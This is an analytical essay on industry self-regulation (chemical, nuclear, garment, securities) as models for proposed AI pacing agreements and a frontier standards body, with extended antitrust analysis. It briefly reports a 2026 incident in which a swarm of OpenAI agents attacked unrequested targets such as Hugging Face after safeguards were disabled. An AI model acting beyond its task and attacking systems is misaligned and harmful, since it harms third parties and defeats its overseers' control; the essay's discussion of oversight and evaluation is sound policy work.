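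Large companies and those with well-known names, which had the most reputation to lose, were more likely to join. King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students which names they recognised. Companies that polluted more than similar ones were also more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that membership could hide heavy polluters by making them look like other companies.

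After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. Total emissions nearly halved over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise its progress while falling behind the rest of the industry. King and Lenox also measured improvement relative to similar plants. Members again did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for lasting differences between companies. Their evidence is therefore stronger that membership did not help than that it did harm.

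Companies choose whether to join, which makes it difficult to compare members with non-members. If the companies that found pollution hardest to reduce joined to get help, members would improve slowly even if the scheme was useful. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, addresses this problem by looking at a company's other plants. If officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, for example, joining costs Dow less because it has to do much of the work anyway. Membership also covers Dow's plant in Louisiana, where nothing else has changed. Plants like the one in Louisiana help to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining.

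Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's 2013 paper covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent, which is equivalent to losing about four years of progress, since the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year. An earlier version of the paper, with fewer plants, found increases of 7 to 9 per cent in some calculations and no clear effect in others, so the exact figure depends heavily on the sample and method. The method also assumes that a cleaner process at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants.

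The same two economists found the opposite for accidents, estimating that membership prevented about three a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants, which would still save an estimated $180 million a year.

One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, whereas routine pollution mostly harms neighbours. A company therefore has reason to use good advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks. If so, Responsible Care helped spread knowledge but was weak at making companies spend money for other people's benefit. A voluntary AI scheme might similarly reduce failures that embarrass a developer in front of its customers but do little about risks to everyone else.

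### Outside certification

The association told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes with "a modernized management system" (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Members would also need a certificate from an outside auditor. Certification began in 2005, every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007, and companies must renew the certificate every three years (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

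Critics of the original scheme had asked for this. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), Andrew King argued that effective schemes need impartial checks as well as pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. But the first results were disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants belonging to members and non-members between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period.

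The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing, because they certify that a company has a system for setting and reviewing goals, and a plant can have such a system and still pollute more than its neighbours. Government rules also covered 75 per cent of what Responsible Care required by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988, which left less for auditors to improve. Both studies end in 2010, so they may have missed slower effects of certification. The industry has kept certification, and in February 2026 Canada's chemical association agreed to make the American model its members' only route to compliance, according to Chemical Processing's *ACC, Canada’s CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* (2026).

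The external auditors that six AI companies promised to hire under the White House Accord could have the same limited effect. An auditor who confirms that a developer has a testing procedure learns much less than one who tests the model.

### The nuclear institute and its inspections

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators misread their instruments, and about half the reactor core melted. Operators at a plant in Ohio had dealt with a similar fault 18 months earlier, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened that December, and every American utility with a nuclear plant joined.

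The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title describes how utility executives saw their position after the accident. Another meltdown anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power and close even well-run plants, so each company depended on the competence of the worst operator.

INPO sends a team to each plant every year or two. Some of its members work for other utilities and return home with ideas and criticisms. The team watches operators in the control room, follows maintenance crews and compares what it sees with the institute's written objectives. It then presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in a private exit meeting, and the institute rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

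These ratings became the institute's main sanction. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives every plant's score by name. An executive with a bad rating had to sit among colleagues whose plants he was endangering. INPO kept the ratings from the public, which made utilities more willing to admit mistakes but prevented outsiders from adding to the pressure. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the government to withhold INPO reports from campaigners who had requested them.

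Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer the utilities own together, could hurt a utility more directly. It required each company to provide a copy of every INPO evaluation as a condition of cover, and later took the ratings into account when setting premiums. A serious accident at one plant would cost all of NEIL's owners money, so each had a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. Federal rules also require nuclear operators to carry property insurance, so a company could not go without it. AI developers have no general duty to insure against the harm their models cause, so an insurer that demanded test results from a developer might lose the customer.

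### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant was an extreme case of this pressure. Austin (1988), a letter from the company's president to the federal regulator, encloses a history of the case by INPO's president, Zack Pate.

INPO's inspectors found declining performance at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the company's chief executive. A year later they gave the plant the lowest rating, 5, and Pate wrote that its standards were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that Pate sent another letter. In spring 1986 he sent a team to check on progress and met the chief executive privately. That October inspectors found some improvement, and INPO raised the rating to 4.

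Five months later, on 31 March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) reports that the NRC had learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and had at times left the control room area unattended. Engineers whom the company had hired from General Electric to make its operators more professional told Philadelphia Electric's managers first, and went to the NRC when that failed. In later interviews with the company, staff described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

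INPO had therefore spent 27 months warning the company without changing its behaviour, and had raised its rating shortly before the truth came out. Inspectors had noticed poor discipline and bad relations between managers and operators, but people behave better when a visiting team is watching. Employees who were there every night found the worst problems. An AI agreement that relied only on scheduled visits would have the same weakness, which is a reason to protect employees who report a breach.

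After the shutdown, INPO became much tougher. It set up an industry panel to advise on the plant's recovery. The company blamed the plant's staff, while INPO and the panel blamed headquarters. When INPO asked for the records of the internal investigation, the company refused, then gave way after Pate insisted.

In January 1988 Pate wrote to the company's board that the operators' conduct was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He said a recent reorganisation would change little because it left the same managers in charge, and he recommended holding them to account. He also asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the utilities that owned part of Peach Bottom, and the NRC. Austin forwarded it, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues".

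Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, both left within months. An NRC transcript shows a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette, answering the commissioners' questions when the company was asking to reopen the plant. The regulator also fined individual operators, and it fined the company $1.25 million, which NRC (1988) describes as the largest penalty ever for a utility. The first reactor did not restart until April 1989, and two years without its electricity cost far more than the fine.

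### How much INPO owed to the regulator

Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase King and Lenox quote. INPO could rarely force a utility to do anything, but a utility that ignored it risked attention from the NRC, which could close its plant. The Peach Bottom case supports this view. INPO's private warnings achieved little before the shutdown, and its letter was much more damaging once the company needed the NRC's permission to restart.

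The NRC had also tried persuasion before it closed the plant. It criticised the company's managers in a formal report in June 1986, and its chairman met the chief executive that November to express concern. Those warnings failed too, even though the NRC had the power to close the plant. The company changed its leadership only after the NRC had done so and INPO had told the board, the insurer and the co-owners who was to blame. INPO contributed detailed knowledge of the plant and the judgment of other nuclear operators, which the company could not easily dismiss as complaints from officials who had never run a reactor.

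Safety improved in INPO's first decade. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Rees gives INPO much of the credit, but the NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when almost every company in an industry joins a scheme at once, there are no non-members left for comparison. INPO and the NRC also both missed at least one serious problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which both organizations had inspected for years, discovered that acid had eaten almost completely through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

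### The Bangladesh Accord

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. An engineer had called it unsafe the day before, but managers ordered the workers back. Auditors working for Western brands had visited factories in the building without checking its structure.

Within weeks, clothing companies and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands and retailers eventually joined, and it covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers. Its steering committee had three company representatives, three union representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, so neither side could outvote the other.

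The Accord required each brand to make its suppliers admit the Accord's engineers and complete repairs by a deadline. The brand also had to make sure that a factory could afford the work, for example by paying higher prices or arranging a loan. If a factory still refused after warnings, every signatory had to stop buying from it. A factory could survive losing one customer, but losing most of the large European brands at once could ruin it.

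A complaint that a brand had neglected these duties went first to the steering committee. Either side could then take it to arbitrators, whose award a court in the brand's home country could enforce. In 2016 the two global unions brought cases against two brands before the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had neither made suppliers complete repairs on time nor helped them pay for the work. The brands argued that the cases were premature because the steering committee had not reached a majority decision. The arbitrators rejected this argument in September 2017 and let the cases proceed.

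Both brands then settled. The terms of the first settlement are secret. In the second, announced in January 2018, the brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers. The amounts were small for a multinational company, but the cases showed that a signatory could not ignore the agreement indefinitely. The cases also depended on the unions, whose members could die if the factories were not repaired. The chemical association's board, by contrast, consisted of executives whose own companies might be punished next if they began punishing laggards.

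When the first Accord expired in May 2018, factories had fixed about 85 per cent of the hazards that engineers had found in their first inspections, and brands had stopped doing business with dozens of factories. No disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza has followed. But the Accord's inspections did not yet include boilers in July 2017, when one exploded and killed 13 people at a factory that had been inspected for fire, electrical and structural dangers. AI developers could likewise pass every agreed test and still cause harm through a capability that nobody had thought to test.

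Factory owners had no seat on the committee. Many resented paying for repairs that foreign buyers had ordered, and a legal challenge in Bangladesh nearly ended the Accord's work there. In 2020 the Accord handed its inspections over to a new council in which factory owners share control with brands and unions. To stay in the country, the Accord had to give the companies under inspection a say in how strict the inspectors would be.

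### Fees scaled to purchases

Each brand paid the Accord in proportion to how much clothing it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. Purchases were easy to measure and reflected a brand's size and its exposure to another factory collapse. The cap favoured the largest buyers but also made their costs predictable.

Larger AI developers are not always more exposed, as the five-developer example shows. Suppose a common body does all the testing for A to E and spends 150, the same total they would have spent separately. The table gives each developer's gain when all five adopt the standard and divide that cost in different ways.

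| Developer | Each pays its own cost | Equal fees | Fees by size | Fees by exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +40 | +50 | +35 | +34 |
| B | +45 | +50 | +42.5 | +34 |
| C | +30 | +30 | +30 | +25 |
| D | +5 | 0 | +7.5 | +13 |
| E | −10 | −20 | −5 | +4 |

Here size means the points by which each developer can cut the shared risk. Equal fees double E's loss. Fees based on size halve it, but E still does better without the agreement. Only fees based on exposure leave all five ahead, since each then pays in proportion to its benefit. But nobody can observe exposure. A developer that had to pay more for being worried would soon claim not to be, whereas its compute or revenue is much harder to hide. Fees based on size, with a discount for the smallest members, might be the best practical compromise. Even with fees based on exposure, E would gain more by staying outside while the others adopted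 the standard, so the agreement would still need some way to enforce it.

### The companies that would not sign

Walmart, Gap and most other large American retailers refused to join the Accord. Gap said it was ready to sign if the others changed the arbitration clause, which it feared could expose it to lawsuits in American courts. In July 2013 these companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Its board had equal numbers of company representatives and outside experts, plus an independent chair, but no unions signed the agreement, and workers could not take a member company to arbitration.

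The Alliance also charged fees by volume, inspected factories and required members to stop buying from those that failed. When it closed at the end of 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of the necessary repairs, a higher share than the Accord had reached when it expired. Each organisation reported its own figures, and the Alliance had fewer than half as many factories, so the comparison does not prove that its approach was better. It is still some evidence against the view that the repairs depended on binding arbitration.

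The two schemes were not independent, because they agreed on a common technical standard and shared several hundred factories. An Alliance supplier often had Accord customers too. The Alliance's members had also chosen to compete with a stricter scheme, and campaigners who expected them to fail were watching. If the Accord had not existed, its rival's members might have promised less.

Factories outside both schemes are a better test of how much customers contributed. The Bangladeshi government inspected about 1,500 of them with international support, and repairs there went much more slowly. This is partly because many were small subcontractors with little money, but they also had no large buyer threatening to leave.

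Business customers could play a similar role in AI. If banks, hospitals and government agencies refused to buy from developers that failed the safety standard, and E lost more from this than the 19 it gains by staying out, E would comply without a vote or a side payment. But each customer would be tempted to keep buying a cheap and capable model while the others boycotted it. The Accord dealt with that temptation by having buyers make binding commitments to one another.

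### Shared reputation in separate markets

All three industries feared for their collective reputation, so this fear cannot explain why INPO and the Accord changed more than Responsible Care did at first. King and Lenox suggest that a chemical association can protect its industry's reputation by improving public opinion without reducing pollution. In nuclear power and garments, inspectors with no stake in the site examined the reactor or building itself. Someone outside the member's control could then impose a penalty that outweighed the burden of complying. The NRC and, less directly, the insurer could penalize a utility, brands could penalize a factory, and unions and arbitrators could penalize a brand.

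Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, had no outside auditor in its first years. Auditors were added later, but they examined only management systems, and a company that lost its certificate could still sell chemicals. *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of the program, argues that the majority of companies, which are willing to comply, may keep doing so only if someone imposes the code on the free-riding minority.

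As with nuclear operators, one AI developer's failure can bring restrictions on all of them. The public and politicians often talk about "AI" as a single thing, as they once did about nuclear power, and few people could say which laboratory's agents had broken into which system in 2026. There are even fewer frontier developers than there were nuclear utilities, so their chief executives could meet in one room and discuss one another's ratings.

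But when INPO began, an American utility was normally the only seller of electricity in its area. A state commission set its prices to cover reasonable costs, which included INPO's dues and most safety improvements. If Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant closed for two years, a utility in Georgia gained no customers. The Georgia utility could lend Philadelphia Electric its best engineers and share its mistakes without helping a competitor.

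AI developers compete for the same customers, and no regulator sets their prices to cover the cost of testing. A Google engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods would learn things that Google could use. Developers could avoid this by employing permanent inspectors who are barred from working for a competitor for some years after they leave. But the inspections would then lack the practical knowledge that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gains by borrowing people who still run reactors.

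Competition among members may matter less for keeping a body like INPO going than for starting one. From the late 1990s many states opened electricity generation to competition, and INPO went on inspecting plants whose owners now sold power in the same markets. By then it had two decades of practice, an insurer that relied on its reports and a regulator that could close a plant. A single nuclear plant also produces too little of a region's electricity for its closure to benefit a rival much, whereas a few months' delay at one leading AI developer could give another the lead.

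## The 2026 plans for a common standards body and a shared slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked his competitors to slow down with him. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, since about that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

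Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei does not explain how he reached this forecast, and that OpenAI had disabled its usual safeguards for the test. These objections weaken the dates in his forecast more than his argument for slowing down. He argues that capabilities are growing faster than developers' control over them, and OpenAI had already lost control of these agents.

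He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He does not want to halt training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

### What the companies would agree on

Amodei proposes three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, permanent access to its offices and systems. Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Their governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

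Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other developers. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, notes that this step requires no coordination between competitors. Evaluators who work in the building every day would also be better placed than a visiting team to notice the kind of problem that INPO's inspectors missed at Peach Bottom.

Coordination between companies is the step that resembles a collective agreement. Holland & Knight give the example of a checkpoint that would require a model able to break into computer systems at a certain success rate to pass specified safety tests before its developer trained it further or released it. According to the firm, Amodei also suggested limits on training compute, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. He says in a footnote that some of this would need "government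 mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

Amodei presents voluntary coordination as second best to regulation. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". But he says in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that laws take time, so companies should set standards together in the meantime. In terms of the five-developer example, he wants A, B and C to start and the government to bring in D and E.

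An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, set out four ways to organise such restraint. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree collectively to pause under certain conditions, or hire a single auditor and all pause if any model failed its tests. Or the law could require both the tests and the pause. The paper named antitrust law as a major obstacle.

By November Amodei had moved closer to the legal route. In the September essay, he described the second step as companies coordinating with government support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes it as democratic governments and industry working together. He outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

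### The replies

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic. Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Neither Altman's reply nor Musk's fully endorsed the plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes.

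Agreement of this kind is weak evidence that a developer will act. A, B, C and D all gain if everyone adopts the standard, so each could honestly praise it and still refuse to go first. Altman's promise about evaluators is stronger evidence, because outsiders can see whether the evaluators arrive. But it commits OpenAI to being watched, not to slowing down.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed a plan for a joint public and private AI regulator, for which the White House had already drafted an executive order. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, an American technology publication. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The White House Accord, the text Zuckerberg preferred, followed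 at the end of the month and created no regulator.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Hassabis, who had proposed in July that an American organisation test the most powerful systems before release, with industry paying most of the cost. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that under his plan companies would submit to reviews voluntarily at first, but could later be required to pass them before entering the market. Amodei preferred a federal agency with the power to block releases from the start. Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States.

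The plan that emerged in September gave government a smaller role than any of these. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some of the group thought it had too few resources. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority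 for Frontier AI*, notes that the authority's enforcement powers remained undefined.

In these accounts, the authority is still a plan. OpenAI confirmed only that the companies were working on the idea, and the working group was still considering candidates for chief executive and had not yet approached some of them. A claim that the authority has already opened would need confirmation from one of the three companies. None of the accounts mentions a voting rule, and 李 reports that even the terms of membership were undecided.

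Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would probably escape the first round of evaluations. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The authority would write the benchmarks used to judge this, so it would control who has to comply, much as the definition of the postal sector determined which German companies had to pay the minimum wage.

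If A, B and C founded the authority, D and E could free ride on it, and C would gain by leaving to do the same. An authority that could neither punish C for leaving nor bind D and E would have the same weakness as the other voluntary agreements. If it later lowered its threshold to cover D and E, and a government enforced its rules, D and E would have to obey rules their competitors had written. Much of the argument about voting rights will probably be about that threshold.

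### The brokers' regulator as a model

The three companies modelled their proposed standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, grew out of the industry codes of 1933. Investment bankers had drawn up one of these codes, and when the Supreme Court ended the code programme, they looked for another way to discipline their competitors. Congress provided one in the Maloney Act of 1938.

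The Act made membership voluntary but allowed the association to forbid its members to give outside dealers better terms than the public. That was enough to ruin many outsiders, because dealers in new securities depended on trade discounts for their income. Suppose an underwriter, the firm that brings a bond to market, sells it to the public at $100 and to other member dealers at $98. A member that resells $1 million of these bonds earns $20,000, while an outsider earns nothing because it has to pay $100.

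Dealers who did not rely on new issues could still stay out of the association, and for some years the government's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised them directly. In 1983 Congress ended that arrangement and required almost every firm that deals with the public to join. In 2007 the association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

AI developers could also make membership valuable by withholding something from outsiders. Google, for example, could withhold the computing capacity it rents out, and members could share early warnings about security flaws only with one another. But a statute expressly allowed the securities dealers to discriminate against outsiders. Without such a statute, AI developers that jointly refused to deal with an outsider on normal terms could be breaking antitrust law.

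Even a statute offers limited protection from antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone connections to a Texas dealer who was not a member, and refused to tell him why. The exchange had a statutory duty to regulate its members, but the Supreme Court held that this did not exempt it from antitrust law when it harmed an outsider without notice or a hearing.

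FINRA's board has both elected and appointed governors. Small firms elect three of them, large firms three and medium-sized firms one. About nine firms in ten are small, so if all firms voted together, the small ones could fill all seven seats. If votes were weighted by number of brokers, the large firms would dominate. Electing governors by size class avoids both results. Governors from outside the industry must also outnumber those from inside it, so the industry governors cannot pass a rule by themselves.

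The outside majority is due in large part to a scandal. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz showed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. In 1996 the SEC concluded that the association had failed to police the dealers who had so much influence over it, and the association gave outsiders more power.

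With a board like FINRA's, A, B and C would need support from some of the outside governors to impose the rule that loses 73. The SEC must also approve most of FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. A standards authority without government oversight would copy the industry-controlled part of this model without the part that gives it legal force.

### Why competitors cannot simply vote to slow down

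Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, but courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or restricting output, are normally illegal *per se*, so courts will not consider a justification for them. Courts judge most other agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

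Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction of output, since competitors would be agreeing to produce less or to slow production. Deciding by majority vote would not remove this risk, because a company that joins an association and accepts its binding rules has made an agreement with the other members, even if it later votes against a particular rule.

The rule of reason also does not allow defendants to argue that competition itself is harmful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous bridges and buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, holding that Congress had decided in favour of competition.

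The argument for pacing looks much like the engineers' argument, since its supporters say that competition over speed leads to dangerous AI. Developers could answer that the engineers suppressed price competition and offered nothing in return, while an AI agreement would leave prices alone and give customers safer models. This defence is stronger for common tests than for a slowdown, because tests help competition by giving customers information, while a slowdown helps only if less competition is good.

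A good motive does not make an agreement legal either. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their very low fees. The Court accepted that higher fees might improve their clients' defence, but still found the boycott illegal per se.

The law makes an exception for competitors that cannot offer a product at all without agreeing on some rules. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football because a league needs common rules to exist, though it then struck the limit down. AI companies can produce models without an agreement, so they would have trouble claiming this exception.

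According to Holland & Knight, companies that agree to slow down together are in a weak position under antitrust law. They are safer if they agree to invest in safety research while each decides its own timetable. But that agreement lacks the commitment that would stop free riding, so A to D are back where they started, with each free to speed up while the others wait.

### Steel companies against plastic pipe

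*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) is the Supreme Court's leading case on a rigged vote over safety standards. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes a model electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 the code approved steel conduit, tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Indian Head made plastic conduit, which was cheaper to install, and proposed adding it to the code. An association panel agreed, and the proposal went to the annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present could reject it.

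The steel companies argued that burning plastic might give off poisonous fumes. They also recruited 230 people to join the association and attend the meeting, and spent more than $100,000 on their fees and expenses. Organisers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote. The plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, it would have won by 390 to 164 without them.

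Although nobody had broken the association's rules, a jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, tripled by law, for sales it lost because the code had not approved its product. The steel companies argued that their conduct was protected as lobbying, since so many governments copied the code. The Court rejected this by seven votes to two, because members of a private association, unlike government officials, have no public duty and often profit from excluding a rival. Companies may still ask officials for a rule that hurts a competitor, as the coal companies did in *Pennington*.

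The Court observed that private safety standards can benefit buyers if the association decides on the merits, using objective expert judgment, and its procedures keep members with a financial interest from biasing the result. The fire association's procedures failed because membership was cheap and each new member had a vote. An AI authority could prevent members from packing the vote if it gave each company and its affiliates a single shared vote.

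Such a limit would not stop a few genuine members with the same interest from outvoting a competitor. If A, B and C voted that downloadable models were unsafe, they might be right, but D could object that its competitors had judged its product. The best protection for A, B and C would be evidence from experts who worked for none of the four companies. Relying on such evidence would also reduce the companies' control, which is one reason a body that is safe under antitrust law tends to be less like a committee of its members.

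### The exemptions that already exist

Congress has relaxed antitrust law for some joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, requires courts to judge companies' joint research and production under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government promptly, anyone who wins an antitrust case against them over that work collects only actual damages instead of triple. In 2004 Congress extended similar treatment to organisations that write standards.

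The Act would help developers who built a joint testing laboratory but would do little for a slowdown, because it excludes most agreements that restrict the partners' other research. Its protection for standards bodies does not extend to the companies that take part, so the authority might pay single damages while Google or OpenAI still faced triple damages. The organisation must also be open, balance the interests involved, allow appeals and decide by consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. A body of three leading companies would find it hard to show that it balances those interests.

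Workers have a wider exemption. Since 1914 American law has held that labour "is not a commodity", and unions may combine to demand better terms. Their agreements with groups of employers also have some protection, even if they limit competition. In *Meat Cutters v. Jewel Tea* (1965), the Supreme Court upheld a contract under which Chicago food shops sold fresh meat only between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The limit affected customers, but it was closely connected to the butchers' working hours.

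If the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" formed unions, they could bargain over some safety matters, such as the right to refuse dangerous work or report it outside the company. A cap on the compute used in a training run would be harder to defend as a working condition. The companies also could not use a union to shield an agreement among themselves from antitrust law, because under *Pennington* a union risks losing its antitrust exemption if it promises some employers that it will impose the same terms on others.

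Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may also jointly lobby Congress to require a slowdown, but they cannot safely agree on the same slowdown themselves, even if officials encourage it. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to support its price under a scheme that grew out of the industry codes, and they said officials had known about it. The Court held that only Congress could make such a scheme legal, not officials who "winked at" it. AI companies would have no better defence if the White House privately asked them to agree on standards.

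### Private lawsuits

Anyone whose business or property is harmed by an antitrust violation can sue for three times the damage. Suppose a pacing agreement delays a product by two months and a court finds that this cost customers $500 million. The members would owe $1.5 billion, and the customers could collect all of it from any one member, which could not then recover a share from the others. In the five-developer example, D gains only 2 from the agreement of four, so a 1% chance of having to pay 200 would cancel its gain.

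A lawsuit can come before any finished agreement or government action. *Buist v. Anthropic* dates from 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff who alleges a conspiracy must present facts that suggest an actual agreement, because similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. An essay that invites others to slow down, followed by replies that praise it, looks more like a public debate than an agreement. The work on the standards authority would give a plaintiff more to investigate because it involves direct contact between competitors, although writing rules for incident reports does not restrict anyone's output.

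### A waiver, guidance or neither

Amodei wants a narrow exemption from antitrust law. Felstead (2026) had already warned in June, in the Lawfare article *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated and verified slowdown Anthropic had suggested. Supporters of a waiver can point out that the law most restricts the agreement that would do most to restrain a race. Companies that fear triple damages will exchange test results but will not agree to slow development.

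Part of the legal basis for an antitrust waiver already exists. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow the approved terms a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would serve the purpose. The government used the section in 2020 for medical supplies. However, the section is usually used to increase production, and a court might doubt that it covers an agreement to slow AI development.

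Others want the antitrust agencies to explain how they apply existing law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes both legislation and guidance. Another article in Lawfare stresses that fear of a Justice Department or Federal Trade Commission investigation can discourage even genuine cooperation on safety, and quotes Anthropic's request for "clarity on antitrust regulation". Much of what the standards authority would do could probably survive the rule of reason. If companies avoid lawful cooperation because they are unsure of the law, guidance removes that obstacle without permitting anyone to restrict output. The agencies could also withdraw it quickly if companies abused it. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the courts, so it would be a weak basis for a shared slowdown.

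Two very different groups want neither the standards body nor the slowdown. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the three companies needed no waiver to work together on safety, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. He is probably right about tests and incident reports, and his view fits a plan that does not limit the pace of development.

Critics of the companies distrust the proposed antitrust waiver and reject it. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies. David Sacks, quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel".

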